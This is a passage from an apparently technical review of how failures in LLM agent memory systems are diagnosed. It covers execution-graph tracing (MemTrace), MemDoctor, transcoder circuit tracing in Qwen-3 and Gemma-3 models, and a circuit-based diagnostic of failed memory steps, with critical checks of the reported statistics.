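| Read the log at once | 0.0% | 52.5% | 5.0% | 17.5% | 18.75% |
| Search the log (MemTrace-OBS) | 7.5% | 87.5% | 55.0% | 35.0% | 46.25% |
| Follow the graph (MemTrace) | 20.0% | 65.8% | 59.2% | 7.5% | 38.13% |

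Naming only the type of error, such as extraction or retrieval, produced much smaller differences:

| Method | Error type correct | Tokens per failure | Minutes per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the log at once | 51.88% | 1.17 million | 0.9 |
| Search the log (MemTrace-OBS) | 53.75% | 0.30 million | 1.0 |
| Follow the graph (MemTrace) | 54.38% | 1.88 million | 4.1 |

Some of the accuracy on error types comes from having few types to choose from. RAG can fail only in retrieval or in the answer, and all three methods identified the type of its failures correctly at least 72% of the time.

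*MemTrace* concludes that following the graph works best when errors arise early, but the evidence for this with GPT-5.4 is weak. The graph's lead over searching the log was fewer than two failures out of 40 on mem0 and five on the long-context baseline. On the other two systems, the graph did worse than searching, and it used six times as many tokens overall. At that rate, diagnosing all 1,514 failures would take about 2.8 billion tokens. The graph helped the weaker GPT-4.1 mini somewhat more, with the model finding 14.2% of the faulty operations using it and 9.4% by searching, but both rates are too low to be much use to a developer.

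Better starting information helped more than the choice between these two methods did on mem0. The team left out the long-context cases and gave the graph method the labelled evidence messages, so it didn't have to search for them. GPT-5.4's accuracy on operations rose from 44.2% to 54.2%, and to 58.3% when the prompt also described how the memory system works.

Results for agents in general are no better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five commercial models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, on transcripts of failed runs. The models correctly identified the failing step in 43% to 52% of short transcripts, which average nine steps, and in 25% to 39% of longer ones, which average 29. The percentages for the longer set all match fractions of 28, which suggests that the best and worst models differed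 by only four transcripts. Still, this is clear progress since 2025, when the best method in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* found 8.77% of the decisive steps in the longer runs. Memory logs can be much longer than these transcripts, covering months of conversation and thousands of operations.

### Why late steps get the blame

Reading the log all at once did worst when errors came early, partly because the logs were too long for the model and the researchers kept only the last 600,000 tokens. In the peanut example, the entries from March and May might have been cut off entirely.

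Searching the log leads to a similar bias for a different reason. The model often searched for words from the correct answer and went straight to operations near the end, where the agent had retrieved entries or written its reply. This works well if the error is there, which explains the 87.5% on RAG. GPT-4.1 mini also made the opposite mistake of attributing a late error to an early step. It treated misleading search results as evidence that retrieval had worked and concluded that the missing fact had been lost during extraction.

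The bias towards the end also appears when the model sees the whole log. In an early version of their system, Jiang and colleagues gave a model the whole memory trace for one question, told it that the answer was wrong and asked which step had failed. On 215 failures, 74% of the first diagnoses named the answer step. Excluding yes-or-no questions, repairs based on these diagnoses corrected 32% of the failures, while asking the model to answer again with more careful reasoning corrected 31%. When the model checked one step at a time, repairs corrected 60% of these failures.

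The errors that Jiang and colleagues planted suggest why. When they changed a stored fact to a plausible wrong value, 97% of the resulting wrong answers quoted the corrupted entry as evidence. The entry looks sound, so a model told only that the answer is wrong has little basis for tracing the error to anything but the reasoning.

Early errors can be hard to find even in single tasks. Chen, Wang and colleagues divided the runs of one agent system, Magentic-One, into three equal parts. Their method located 8% of the decisive errors in the first part, 19% of those in the middle and 52% of those in the last. They suggest that a bad plan may have no visible effect until later steps fail, while late failures tend to leave clear traces such as mismatched web pages.

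### Repairing mem0 with the diagnoses

Diagnoses that are only sometimes right can still be useful if a developer combines many of them. *MemTrace* used GPT-5.4 to summarise its findings on mem0, and one pattern was that the system repeatedly lost what the assistant had said. In one conversation, the assistant gave the user a list of music venues in Portland. The extraction step returned nothing, so the agent couldn't recall the venues later. The model had followed the extraction prompt, but the prompt was faulty because it limited storage to facts from the user's messages.

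The researchers then tried to repair such faults automatically. They took three LoCoMo conversations, one per round, and used the graph method to diagnose mem0's wrong answers. Another program rewrote only the prompts involved in the operations it blamed. Mem0 has three prompts that could change, one each for extraction, updates and answers. For comparison, the researchers ran the same procedure without a diagnosis. On the remaining seven conversations, mem0 scored as follows:

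| Prompts | LoCoMo score |
|---|---|
| Original | 59.08% |
| Rewritten with diagnoses | 66.70% |
| Rewritten without diagnoses | 44.73% |

The improvement is substantial, but it might be smaller against a fairer baseline. Without a diagnosis, the program was given only the final answer step of each failure but still had to rewrite all three prompts. It therefore changed the extraction and update prompts with no record of what those steps had done, and the 14-point drop shows how harmful that can be. Letting it rewrite only the answer prompt would have been a fairer test. The diagnoses also used the labelled evidence and the description of mem0. Without a comparison that used the evidence but no graph, it is hard to say how much the graph contributed.

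### What the record has to contain

An execution graph covers only what developers chose to record. To record anything, they need access to the memory system's code, which customers of a managed service don't have. They must also decide how finely to divide the work into operations, and a diagnosis can't be more precise than those operations. In EverMemOS, for example, an LLM judges whether the first search found enough and may then start another. *MemTrace* records all of this as one operation, because when the LLM accepts inadequate results, it isn't clear whether to blame the search or the judgement.

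Errors are much harder to locate when the record omits the inputs to each step. Chen, Wang and colleagues collected 220 failures from three agent systems, with the full input and output of each step. Their main method found the decisive step in 30% of cases with the complete record and in 17% with only the agents' outputs. Rerunning parts of the task to test suspected steps raised the success rate with the complete record from 30.3% to 33.3%. Many logs of memory systems would presumably have the same gap if they list what the agent stored but not the prompt that led it to do so.

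A complete record also contains everything the user has told the agent, including memory entries the agent later changed or deleted. The conversations in *MemTrace*'s benchmark are synthetic, so privacy wasn't a concern. For real users, *MemTrace* recommends informed consent, restricted access, secure storage and, where possible, anonymisation. When a user asks the agent to forget something, it also has to be deleted from the record.

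The search also assumes that each failure has one root cause. Suppose Friday's menu has to suit both the user's peanut allergy and a guest's vegetarian diet, and the agent lost the two facts in unrelated updates. Correcting either update alone would still give a bad menu, so no single operation fits the definition of a root cause. The appendix to *MemTrace* extends the definition to the smallest set of operations that would fix the answer if corrected together, but the current program doesn't search for such sets.

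### Without the correct answer

The most serious obstacle to using this in a deployed agent is that the method starts from the correct answer. A user who complains about satay may supply it, but often nobody will. The appendix tests what this does to the opening search, measured by the share of the labelled evidence messages that appear among the first eight results:

| What the program searches with | Evidence found |
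|---|---|
| Question and correct answer | 70.34% |
| Question and the agent's wrong answer | 62.20% |
| Question alone | 59.50% |

A wrong answer can help the search because it may still contain a relevant name or a partly correct fact. Adding it to the question improved the search for mem0 and EverMemOS but made it worse for the other two systems. For the long-context baseline, the share fell from 70.9% with the question alone to 64.4% with the wrong answer added.

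These figures cover only the starting point. The model also has the correct answer while it judges each operation, and *MemTrace* doesn't report how often the model would name the right operation without that answer. For general agent failures, Chen, Wang and colleagues found that accuracy at identifying the faulty step fell from 30.3% to 26.1% when the model had no reference answer. The loss could be larger for memory, because a model checking the May update without the answer might see nothing wrong with an entry about a nephew.

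MemDoctor, the finished system from Jiang and colleagues, doesn't need the correct answer. It starts from the agent's reply and has the model list the facts the question requires. It then looks for each fact in the retrieved entries, lower-ranked entries and earlier versions of entries, and accepts a claimed location only if the fact is there. If none of these states the fact correctly, it attributes the error to extraction and rewrites the entry from the original conversation.

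In one test, an assistant had said that a well-placed warehouse could cut delivery times by 20–40%, and the researchers removed the number from the stored entry. The agent answered "A significant amount". The model at first found no error because the answer matched the entry. A separate check found that the amount was missing from the entry, and the system restored it.

This procedure can identify the wrong cause when a question requires a total. If a user asks how much they spent over several sessions, the model often lists the total as the missing fact. No entry contains the total, so the system usually attributes the error to extraction, even though the separate amounts may all be in the store.

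Because MemDoctor has no information about which answers are wrong, it has to check every one. On 1,711 questions, it corrected 94 of the 467 wrong answers and made 44 of the 1,244 right ones wrong, which raised accuracy from 72.7% to 75.6%. It also overturned some correct refusals to answer.

Wrong values are harder for the model to detect than missing ones because a wrong value still answers the question, as the warehouse entry would have if it had said 50–60%. In two-thirds of the cases where Jiang and colleagues planted a false value, the model detected no error until they told it that the answer was incorrect. Even then, it mostly attributed the error to the answer step. With this feedback and up to five attempts, it identified the right step at least once in 67% of all the planted failures they tested. MemDoctor's checks against the store all pass when every entry and every earlier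 version contain the same wrong value.

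## What happens inside the model during memory steps?

An execution record contains only the text that enters and leaves each model call. When Qwen-3 0.6B replaced a fact about the user's car with an unrelated one about hiking, the record would have contained the prompt and the command UPDATE, but not how the model got from one to the other. Mao and colleagues therefore examined the model's internal activity during extraction, the retention decision and answering. They used small models with public parameters so that they could read and change the numbers at every stage of the computation. They did not trace retrieval because it makes no model call in these systems.

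### Layers, attention and feed-forward blocks

The models are transformers, the standard design for LLMs. A transformer turns each input token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, 28 in Qwen-3 0.6B and 40 in Qwen-3 14B. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, which processes information within a single position (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025).

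Suppose the prompt contains the entry "User has a severe peanut allergy" and the model is about to name a dish. Attention could bring information about the allergy to the position where the answer begins, and the feed-forward blocks there could use it to make satay less likely.

Both blocks add their output to the numbers already at that position. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write out the steps. In simplified form, if $x$ is the list of numbers at one position as it enters a layer, then

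$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \text{Attention}(x, \text{earlier positions}), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

where MLP, short for multilayer perceptron, is the feed-forward block.

### How a transcoder makes a block readable

The individual units of a feed-forward block are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to many unrelated things. A transcoder is a second network that researchers train to imitate the block using components that are easier to interpret. It takes the same input $x$ and computes

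$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each number in $z$ is the activation of one feature. ReLU sets negative values to zero, and the matrices $W$ and lists $b$ are learned in training, which minimises

$$\|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The first term penalises the transcoder when its output differs from the real block's. The second penalises it for activating features, so it learns to use only a few at a time. Qwen-3 8B, for example, represents each position with 4,096 numbers, while the transcoder for each layer has 163,840 features, nearly all of them zero on any given input.

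Researchers work out what a feature responds to by looking at the text that activates it most. Dunefsky and colleagues found a feature in GPT-2 small, an older model, that responds to fragments of mostly Polish surnames, such as "kowski" and "owsky". They also examined 50 random features from another model, without knowing which method had produced them, and saw a clear pattern in 41. The labels are still judgements, and a feature labelled "surnames" may also respond to something else.

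### Tracing a circuit and testing it

A circuit is a set of connected features that together help produce a particular output. *Circuit Tracing* introduced the approach of tracing one through a "replacement model", in which transcoders stand in for the feed-forward blocks. To make the influences easy to calculate, the method fixes the attention patterns at the values they had for that prompt, along with the factors that rescale the numbers between blocks. The influence of one feature on a later one is then a simple product, which *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) writes as

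$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the earlier feature $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of its connection to the later feature $t$. Following the strongest connections from the prompt to the next word gives the circuit.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, applied the method to sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". Qwen-3 14B continues with "an", which is correct only because the next word will be "accountant". In the circuit, features for "accountant" were already active, and these activated other features that favour "an".

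A traced circuit is a hypothesis until somebody tests it, because information can be present in a model's activity without the model using it. The usual test is ablation, which here means setting features to zero and measuring what changes. When Hanna and Ameisen set the features for the planned word to zero, the model became less likely to write "an". In cases where the model had wrongly written "a", multiplying those features by five made "an" much more likely, while multiplying random features didn't help.

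Mao and colleagues used the same transcoders. For each model and each of the three memory steps, they traced circuits on 200 prompts that the model handled correctly. Each prompt ended partway through the model's output, just before the word that would show the model's choice. The retention prompt, for example, contained an old memory and a new fact and stopped just before the command. They used 140 of the 200 traced cases to find the features that recurred most often and kept the other 60 for testing.

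In the test, they switched off the ten most recurrent features and recorded the average change in the probability of the word the model would have chosen, $\overline{\Delta p}_{\text{circuit}}$. They repeated this with random features that were active in the same layers at the same position. The causal gap is the difference between the two:

$$\text{causal gap} = \left|\,\overline{\Delta p}_{\text{circuit}} - \overline{\Delta p}_{\text{random}}\,\right|$$

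For retention decisions in Qwen-3 0.6B, switching off the circuit features lowered the probability of the chosen command by 20.9 percentage points, while switching off random features raised it by 5.0 points. The causal gap is the difference between these two effects, 25.9 points, and about a fifth of it comes from the random features.

### Control before content

These are the causal gaps with mem0's prompts:

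| Model | Extraction | Retention decision | Answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 0.004 | 0.259 | 0.012 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 0.697 | 0.417 | 0.374 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 0.224 | 0.172 | 0.142 |
| Qwen-3 14B | 0.351 | 0.048 | 0.146 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.33 |

In Qwen-3 0.6B, the method detected a circuit for retention decisions (95% confidence interval 0.198 to 0.321) but not for extraction or answering, whose intervals include zero. At 4B, all three steps have large gaps. Google's Gemma-3 models show the same order, with retention decisions first, so the order is less likely to be a result of how Qwen-3 in particular was trained.

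In a small model, features that help it choose whether to add, update, delete or do nothing appear before detectable features for extracting a fact or answering from one. Mao and colleagues call this "control before content". They suggest that choosing is easier because there are only four options, while a fact or an answer could be almost anything.

This would fit the mistake about the car. A model could have a working mechanism for selecting UPDATE but not represent the two facts well enough to detect that they are unrelated. However, the car is a single example, and the researchers traced only correct decisions, so nobody has shown that this caused the mistake.

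The model size at which the content circuits appear is also uncertain. Mao and colleagues tested no Qwen-3 model between 0.6B and 4B, although there is a 1.7B version, which Hanna and Ameisen studied. The circuits could have formed anywhere in that range.

A larger gap also does not mean that a model is better at a step. The gap for retention decisions is more than five times as large at 0.6B as at 14B, but the smaller model is not better at deciding when to overwrite a memory. Larger models may spread the work over more features, so that switching off ten has less effect. For extraction, switching off 100 features instead of ten raised the gap from 0.224 to 0.358 in the 8B model, but only from 0.697 to 0.721 in the 4B model. Spreading the work over more features therefore explains part of the decline after 4B, but even with 100 features switched off, the 8B model's gap is only about half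 that of the 4B model.

### The exception in A-MEM

With A-MEM's prompts, the 0.6B model had detectable circuits for extraction and retention decisions, but not for answering. Mao and colleagues therefore limit their "control before content" claim to mem0. They suggest that the output format matters, because A-MEM asks for keywords, a short description and tags, while mem0 asks for complete sentences.

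The extraction test may offer a simpler explanation, because it measures only one word of the output. In mem0's prompt, the output already begins with "User", so the next word is usually a verb, such as "is" in "User is planning a trip to Hawaii". In A-MEM's prompt, the next word is the first keyword, which could be "Hawaii" itself. The A-MEM test is closer to measuring whether the model has picked out the content, and on that test the 0.6B model does have features that help it do so.

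The retention decision also requires the model to process some content. In the 8B model, the circuit for this decision begins with features in layers 13 to 18 that respond to what the user said, regardless of which command the model then chooses. Features in layers 19 to 28 then select the command. "Control before content" is therefore best read as a description of which tests gave a detectable result at each model size.

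### Late features shared by extraction and answering

In models with 4B or more parameters, the circuits for extraction and answering meet in a late-layer cluster of features that Mao and colleagues call a hub. The hub is in the last layer of the 4B model, the second-to-last layer of the 8B model and the last two layers of the 14B model.

When the 8B model processes the message "I'm planning a trip to Hawaii," for example, features in layer 22 respond to the subject of the statement, features in layer 28 to particular words, and features in layer 34 to broader categories. The layer-34 cluster appeared in 45 of the 60 extraction cases set aside for testing. In the answering step, switching it off lowered the probability of the answer about 47 times as much as switching off a random feature from the same layer.

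The two circuits overlap modestly. The researchers compared the 30 most recurrent features for each step using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared features by the number that appear in either list. In the Qwen-3 models, the scores correspond to five to eight shared features out of 30 for extraction and answering, and zero to four for extraction and the retention decision.

Shared features don't by themselves show a shared mechanism. At 0.6B, extraction and answering share seven features, more than at 8B or 14B, although neither step has a detectable circuit at that size. The features for answering with two memory systems, mem0 and A-MEM, also overlap most at 0.6B, where 14 of 30 match. In that model, the features for answering with mem0 respond only to formatting, so much of the overlap may reflect similar prompts.

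Mao and colleagues describe the hub as "recruited, not created", meaning that memory systems use something the model already had. In one sense this has to be true, because Mem0 and A-MEM send text to a model whose parameters don't change, so they can't add features to it. The researchers also make more interesting claims about what the hub does, which they tested in two ways.

#### Transplanting activity between prompts

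The first test copied the activations of ten hub features from one prompt into an unrelated one. If the features held the answer itself, the model should have answered the second prompt with the first prompt's answer.

This never happened, but the transplant often changed the output in other ways. Transplanting activity between answering prompts in the 8B model changed the predicted word in 110 of 200 cases. Transplants from answering prompts to extraction prompts changed it in 185 of 200, and transplants in the other direction changed it in 20. The researchers conclude that the hub carries information about how the model is using the text it was given, not a particular answer.

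Another possible explanation is that transplanting activity from another prompt simply disrupts the model. The researchers tried to rule this out by transplanting other features, which changed nothing. But they chose those features by position in the list, at a fixed distance from the hub features in the same layers. Almost all features are inactive on any given prompt, so most of these were probably zero in both prompts, and transplanting them would have replaced zero with zero. Random active features, like those in the ablation test, would have made a fairer comparison.

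The effect also nearly disappears in the other models. The same transplant changed none of 200 predictions at 4B and ten at 14B.

#### Steering towards or away from memory

The second test asked whether the hub controls how much the model relies on memory when memory conflicts with what it learned in training. The researchers took questions like "What is the capital of France?" and wrote three prompts for each. One included a memory with the right answer, one included a memory with a wrong answer, and one had no memory. With $z$ standing for the hub's activity, they defined a direction

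$$d = \tfrac{1}{2}(z_{\text{right}} + z_{\text{wrong}}) - z_{\text{none}}$$

which represents what changes in the hub when any memory is present. They then added $\beta d$ to the hub's activity on the prompts with a wrong memory and measured the margin

$$M = \log P(\text{answer in memory}) - \log P(\text{answer from training})$$

If $d$ really represents reliance on memory, a positive $\beta$ should raise $M$ and a negative one should lower it. The table shows the change in $M$:

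| Model | β = −2 | β = −1 | β = +1 | β = +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | −1.53 | −0.41 | −0.42 | −1.39 |
| Qwen-3 8B | −0.85 | −0.53 | +0.10 | −0.09 |
| Qwen-3 14B | −0.84 | −0.43 | +0.30 | +0.40 |

The 14B model behaves as predicted. The 8B model does so mainly when $\beta$ is negative. In the 4B model, a push in either direction lowers $M$.

### A steering result with the wrong sign

A further experiment was meant to show that this direction is specific to memory. The researchers gave the 8B model the same facts either as retrieved memories under a "MEMORY" heading or as an ordinary block of text before the question. They calculated a direction from each kind of prompt and tried both directions on both kinds, with $\beta = +1$:

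| Direction calculated from | Change in M on memory prompts | Change in M on ordinary-text prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Memory prompts | −2.30 | +1.02 |
| Ordinary-text prompts | −0.02 | +0.32 |

Mao and colleagues count −2.30 as the success, explaining that "Dampening reduces memory reliance", and say that +1.02 has the wrong sign. Their criterion for the previous test implies the opposite. Pushing in the positive direction should make the model rely more on memory, but −2.30 means that the answer in memory became about ten times less likely relative to the answer from training (assuming natural logarithms). By that criterion, the memory direction worked as predicted only on the prompts that weren't presented as memory.

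The word "dampening" suggests that they may have reversed a sign, or used $\beta = -1$ and labelled it +1. Neither mistake would fully reconcile the two experiments, because $\beta = -1$ changed $M$ by −0.53 in the earlier one, less than a quarter of the change in the later one. The two experiments may also have used different questions. The paper describes the earlier test as using general-knowledge questions, but then says that the later test reused the earlier test's prompts, which came from LongMemEval.

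Until somebody resolves this, the experiment doesn't support the claim that memory prompts use their own functional direction in the hub. The comparison of the directions themselves is more reliable. Their cosine similarity is 0.736, compared with 0.942 for two directions calculated from separate halves of the memory prompts. Presenting facts as memories therefore changes the hub's activity somewhat, but what the change does is unclear.

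### Can stronger features repair a memory?

If certain features help a model extract facts and answer from them, making them stronger might reduce memory failures. Mao and colleagues tried this in the full mem0 pipeline on LongMemEval. They multiplied the main extraction and answering features by a fixed amount and measured the share of facts that the system recorded:

| Strength of the features | 0.6B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
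|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switched off | 53.6% | 79.4% | 24.0% | 96.8% |
| Normal | 54.0% | 83.8% | 90.0% | 92.2% |
| ×2 | 53.2% | 83.8% | 92.2% | 92.2% |
| ×3 | 51.8% | 74.4% | 92.8% | 91.8% |
| ×5 | 21.8% | 21.8% | 93.2% | 79.4% |
| ×10 | 54.6% | 86.6% | 91.8% | 96.4% |

Only the 8B model improved at every strength except ×10, where its share of correct answers fell slightly below the starting 57.4%. Its other gains were at least two points, and its highest share was 59.8%, or 12 more correct answers out of 500. Choosing the intervention based on a failure diagnostic raised its share to 61.4%, but the same approach improved the other models by at most 1.4 points.

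The results for the other models are hard to interpret. In the 14B model, switching the features off and multiplying them by ten both raised the share of recorded facts. Multiplying them by five lowered the share to exactly 21.8% in both the 0.6B and 4B models, while multiplying by ten brought it slightly above normal in both. Mao and colleagues suggest a "resonance" at ×5 in the 4B model, but the identical figures could also come from an error in the table. Intervening on random features changed the results by less than one point, so the swings aren't just noise from intervening.

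In these figures, the causal gap also predicts little about the whole pipeline. The 4B model has by far the largest gap for extraction, but switching off its features reduced recorded facts by only 4.4 points. The reduction was 66 points in the 8B model, whose gap is a third as large. This may be partly because the test measures only one word. If switching off features makes the model write "User wants to visit Hawaii" instead of "User is planning a trip to Hawaii", the probability of the original verb falls sharply, but the fact still reaches the store.

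### What the tracing leaves out

With its features at normal strength, Qwen-3 0.6B recorded 54% of the facts and answered 34% of the questions correctly. Some part of the model must produce these results, even though the method found no circuit for them. Poor transcoders probably don't explain the missing circuit, because the replacement model for this size chose the same next word as the original 98.7% of the time. Switching off the much larger set of features in the table barely changed the results, which suggests that the computation isn't spread over many features either. This evidence isn't conclusive, since the 14B model also withstood the loss of features that the smaller ablation test had shown to matter.

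Attention is a more likely place to look. Mao and colleagues held the attention patterns fixed both when they traced circuits and when they switched features off, so their results cover only the route through the feed-forward blocks. Answering from memory often means copying a word from an entry in the prompt, and attention moves information between positions. A small model might answer a question about a trip by copying "Hawaii" from the entry, with little contribution from the features the method can detect. If the model failed because it attended to the wrong entry, the traced circuit would not show why it attended there.

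Newer methods can trace some of this. Kamath and colleagues extended Anthropic's circuit tracing to explain attention patterns in terms of interactions between features. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* describes a method that identifies the signals causing attention between a particular pair of tokens, without a replacement model. Applying either method to Qwen-3 0.6B would directly test whether it has a content mechanism that Mao and colleagues missed.

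Another limit is that they traced only correct outputs, which shows how a step works only when it succeeds. A failed extraction might involve the same features at lower strength, different features, or the right features acting on the wrong entry. Hanna and Ameisen compared correct and incorrect outputs. When the 4B and 8B models wrongly wrote "a" before a word like "accountant", far fewer features for the planned word were active than when they correctly wrote "an". The equivalent experiment for memory would trace the same model on allergy remarks that it recorded and ones that it missed.

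## Can internal signals identify the failed step?

Extraction, retention decisions and answering rely on partly different features, and Mao and colleagues used those differences to build a diagnostic. Given an answer already known to be wrong, it identifies the step that failed. With Qwen-3 8B, it was correct in 76.2% of cases.

### How the diagnostic works

Suppose an agent has suggested satay to a user with a peanut allergy, and a tester has marked the answer wrong. The procedure is as follows:

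1. Rebuild the prompt that the answering model received, with the same question and the same five entries.
2. Run the model and record the probability of the first token of its answer. Since the answer was wrong, this is normally the start of a wrong answer.
3. Switch off 30 features associated with extraction and record how far that probability falls. Restore them, then do the same for the retention features and the answering features.
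4. Blame the step whose features caused the largest fall.

In symbols, if $p$ is the original probability and $p_o$ is the probability with the features for step $o$ switched off, the diagnostic names

$$\hat{o} = \underset{o}{\arg\max}\;(p - p_o)$$

The 30 features for each step come from circuits traced on successful runs. They consist of the ten features that recur most often in each of three groups of layers. For retention decisions in the 8B model, the groups are layers 13 to 18, 19 to 26, and 27 to 35.

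The method needs no labelled failures for training. Someone has to flag an answer as wrong, but the method doesn't need the right answer, whereas *MemTrace* starts its search from it. The method also takes little compute, since each failure requires one run of the answering prompt and three ablations.

### Results on 193 failures

To test the diagnostic, Mao and colleagues ran mem0 on the 500 LongMemEval questions and kept the answers that shared few words with the reference answer. With the 8B model, this left 193 failures. They labelled 76 as extraction failures, 38 as retention failures and 79 as answering failures, then compared several ways of recovering those labels.

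| Method | Trained on labelled failures | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit diagnostic | No | 76.2% |
| DeepSeek model reading the full trace | No | 73.1% |
| Classifier using the model's raw internal activity | Yes | 67.4% |
| Classifier using data from the pipeline | Yes | 63.4% |
| Output entropy | No | 51.5% |
| Always naming the most common step | No | 51.0% |
| Rules based on the answer's wording | No | 45.4% |

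Output entropy measures how uncertain a model is about what to write next, and this baseline selects the step with the highest entropy as the failed one. Its low score fits the idea that a model can make a memory error without showing high uncertainty.

The next table shows how often the diagnostic named each step:

| Labelled step | Named extraction | Named retention | Named answering |
|---|---|---|---|
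| Extraction | 59 | 8 | 9 |
| Retention | 3 | 29 | 6 |
| Answering | 5 | 15 | 59 |

The diagnostic found about three-quarters of the failures at each step. Of the 67 failures it classified as extraction, 59 (88%) were correct, compared with only 29 of the 52 (56%) it classified as retention, so a developer looking for a bad update would often find nothing wrong. Mao and colleagues attribute the confusion between retention and answering to the two steps using neighbouring layers.

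Accuracy was lower with the other model sizes and on other benchmarks. The tests on LoCoMo and MemoryAgentBench, which includes histories of up to 1.2 million tokens, reused the 8B model's features unchanged.

| Model and benchmark | Extraction | Retention | Answering | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, LongMemEval | 58.5% | 48.8% | 63.9% | 57.1% |
| 8B, LongMemEval | 77.6% | 76.3% | 74.7% | 76.2% |
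| 14B, LongMemEval | 70.2% | 72.7% | 68.2% | 70.4% |
| 8B, LoCoMo | 67.6% | 71.8% | 65.4% | 68.3% |
| 8B, MemoryAgentBench | 70.0% | 76.7% | 70.8% | 72.5% |

The features therefore carry over to new questions reasonably well. The poor result at 4B is harder to explain. Mao and colleagues say that the circuits for content have only just formed at that size, but the 4B model also has the largest causal gaps of the four Qwen-3 models at every step. Features that strongly affect a successful step may not help much in identifying that step when it fails.

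Accuracy also depends on how many entries the system retrieves. The researchers varied how many old memories the retention step compared with each new fact and how many entries the answering model received, rebuilding the feature sets each time. Accuracy was 76.2% at the default of five for both, and ranged from 65.4% to 75.2% across the six alternatives. The headline figure is therefore the best of seven results, and a developer with a different configuration should probably expect lower accuracy.

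### Problems with the comparison

The diagnostic was correct on 147 of the 193 failures, and the DeepSeek judge on 141. The judge's accuracy is well within the 95% confidence interval for the diagnostic's, which runs from about 70% to 82%. A judge that reads the trace works with any model, while the diagnostic needs a model with public parameters and a set of trained transcoders. The diagnostic's lead over the classifier trained on raw activity is larger, at 17 cases, but that classifier had fewer than 200 training examples, which may have been too few.

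The four weakest baselines in the table of methods seem to have been scored on a different set of failures from the diagnostic. The most common label accounts for 79 of the 193 cases, so always naming it would score 40.9%, not the 51.0% reported. None of the four scores corresponds to a whole number of cases out of 193, but all four do out of 194 (51.0% is 99 of 194). Mao and colleagues may have calculated them on an earlier set with a different mix of labels. If so, the table doesn't show exactly how far the diagnostic outperforms them.

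The labels are uncertain as well. The paper says in one place that records from the pipeline determined all three kinds of label, and in another that an LLM judge decided which failures belonged to retention. On a sample of 100 LongMemEval failures, the judge agreed with people 84% of the time. If 16% of the labels were wrong, the diagnostic's true accuracy could be anywhere from 60% to 92%, depending on how often its verdicts matched the wrong labels. For LoCoMo and MemoryAgentBench, an LLM judge assigned every label and agreed with people 82% and 79% of the time, respectively.

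Even a correct label can lead a developer to the wrong repair. The researchers label a failure as an answering failure whenever the fact is in the store but the answer is wrong. If the allergy entry ranked sixth in a search that returns five, they would still use that label, although the answering model never saw the entry. The developer might then change the prompt or the model when the search needed fixing. The diagnostic can't separate search failures from answering failures, because search makes no model call and so has no features to switch off.

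Choosing failures by word overlap also leaves out some of the most deceptive ones. An answer counted as a failure if its token F1, a score based on how many words it shares with the reference, was below 0.3. If the reference is "eight weeks" and the agent says "six weeks", half the words match, so the error is left out. The cutoff also includes answers like "I don't know", which aren't silent failures. The effect was largest for the 14B model, which got about 207 of the 500 questions wrong by the paper's main accuracy measure but contributed only 113 failures.

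### Can the last model call reveal an earlier mistake?

The diagnostic examines only the call that writes the answer, even when it attributes the failure to a call made months earlier. This can't work in every case, because the answering model can receive the same prompt whether extraction missed the allergy, a bad update deleted it or search ranked it too low. When the prompts are identical, the ablations have the same effects, so the diagnostic identifies the same step each time and is right in at most one of the three cases.

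The method can therefore succeed only if failures at different steps tend to lead to different final prompts. They may often do so. A bad update might leave two conflicting versions of a fact among the retrieved entries, and features that help the model compare an old memory with a new fact could respond to the conflict. A fact missed at extraction might leave only entries on other subjects. But Mao and colleagues don't show that this happens. They show that the steps use partly separate features, which doesn't explain why the features of a step that failed earlier should contribute most to the final answer.

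The diagnostic could also be responding to the type of question. Questions about facts that changed over time probably produce more retention failures than questions about a single remark. If questions about changed facts also activated features for comparing old and new facts, the diagnostic would often correctly identify retention as the failed step without detecting any trace of the bad update.

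Running the diagnostic on correct answers would help test this. If it identified retention as the failed step just as often when the agent answered the same kind of question correctly, its output would depend on the question and not the failure. Another test would be to plant errors at known steps, as Jiang and colleagues did for MemDoctor, and check whether the diagnostic's output changed with the planted step when the question stayed the same. Mao and colleagues report neither test.

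Correct answers also pose a more practical problem. The diagnostic always flags the step with the largest of the three falls in probability, so it would flag one even for a good menu. The experiment used the answer key to remove correct answers before applying the diagnostic. Mao and colleagues conclude that circuit signatures can "monitor agent memory", but their evidence supports only the narrower use they also propose, analysing logged failures that somebody has already found.

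### Signals that aim at detection

Other researchers have looked for internal signs that an answer is wrong, without knowing the right answer. Most of this work is about hallucination in general or about RAG, not agent memory, but an agent that answers from retrieved entries works much like a RAG system.

Semantic entropy, a method from 2024, measures whether a model keeps changing its answer. A program asks the same question several times and groups the answers by meaning. If a share $p_c$ of the answers falls into group $c$, then

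$$\text{semantic entropy} = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

If a user asks "Do I have any allergies?" ten times and the agent always says peanuts, the entropy is zero. If it says peanuts five times and shellfish five times, the entropy is about 0.69 (using natural logarithms), which suggests that it is guessing. Asking ten times takes a lot of compute, so a later version of the method trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the entropy from the model's internal activity in a single run.

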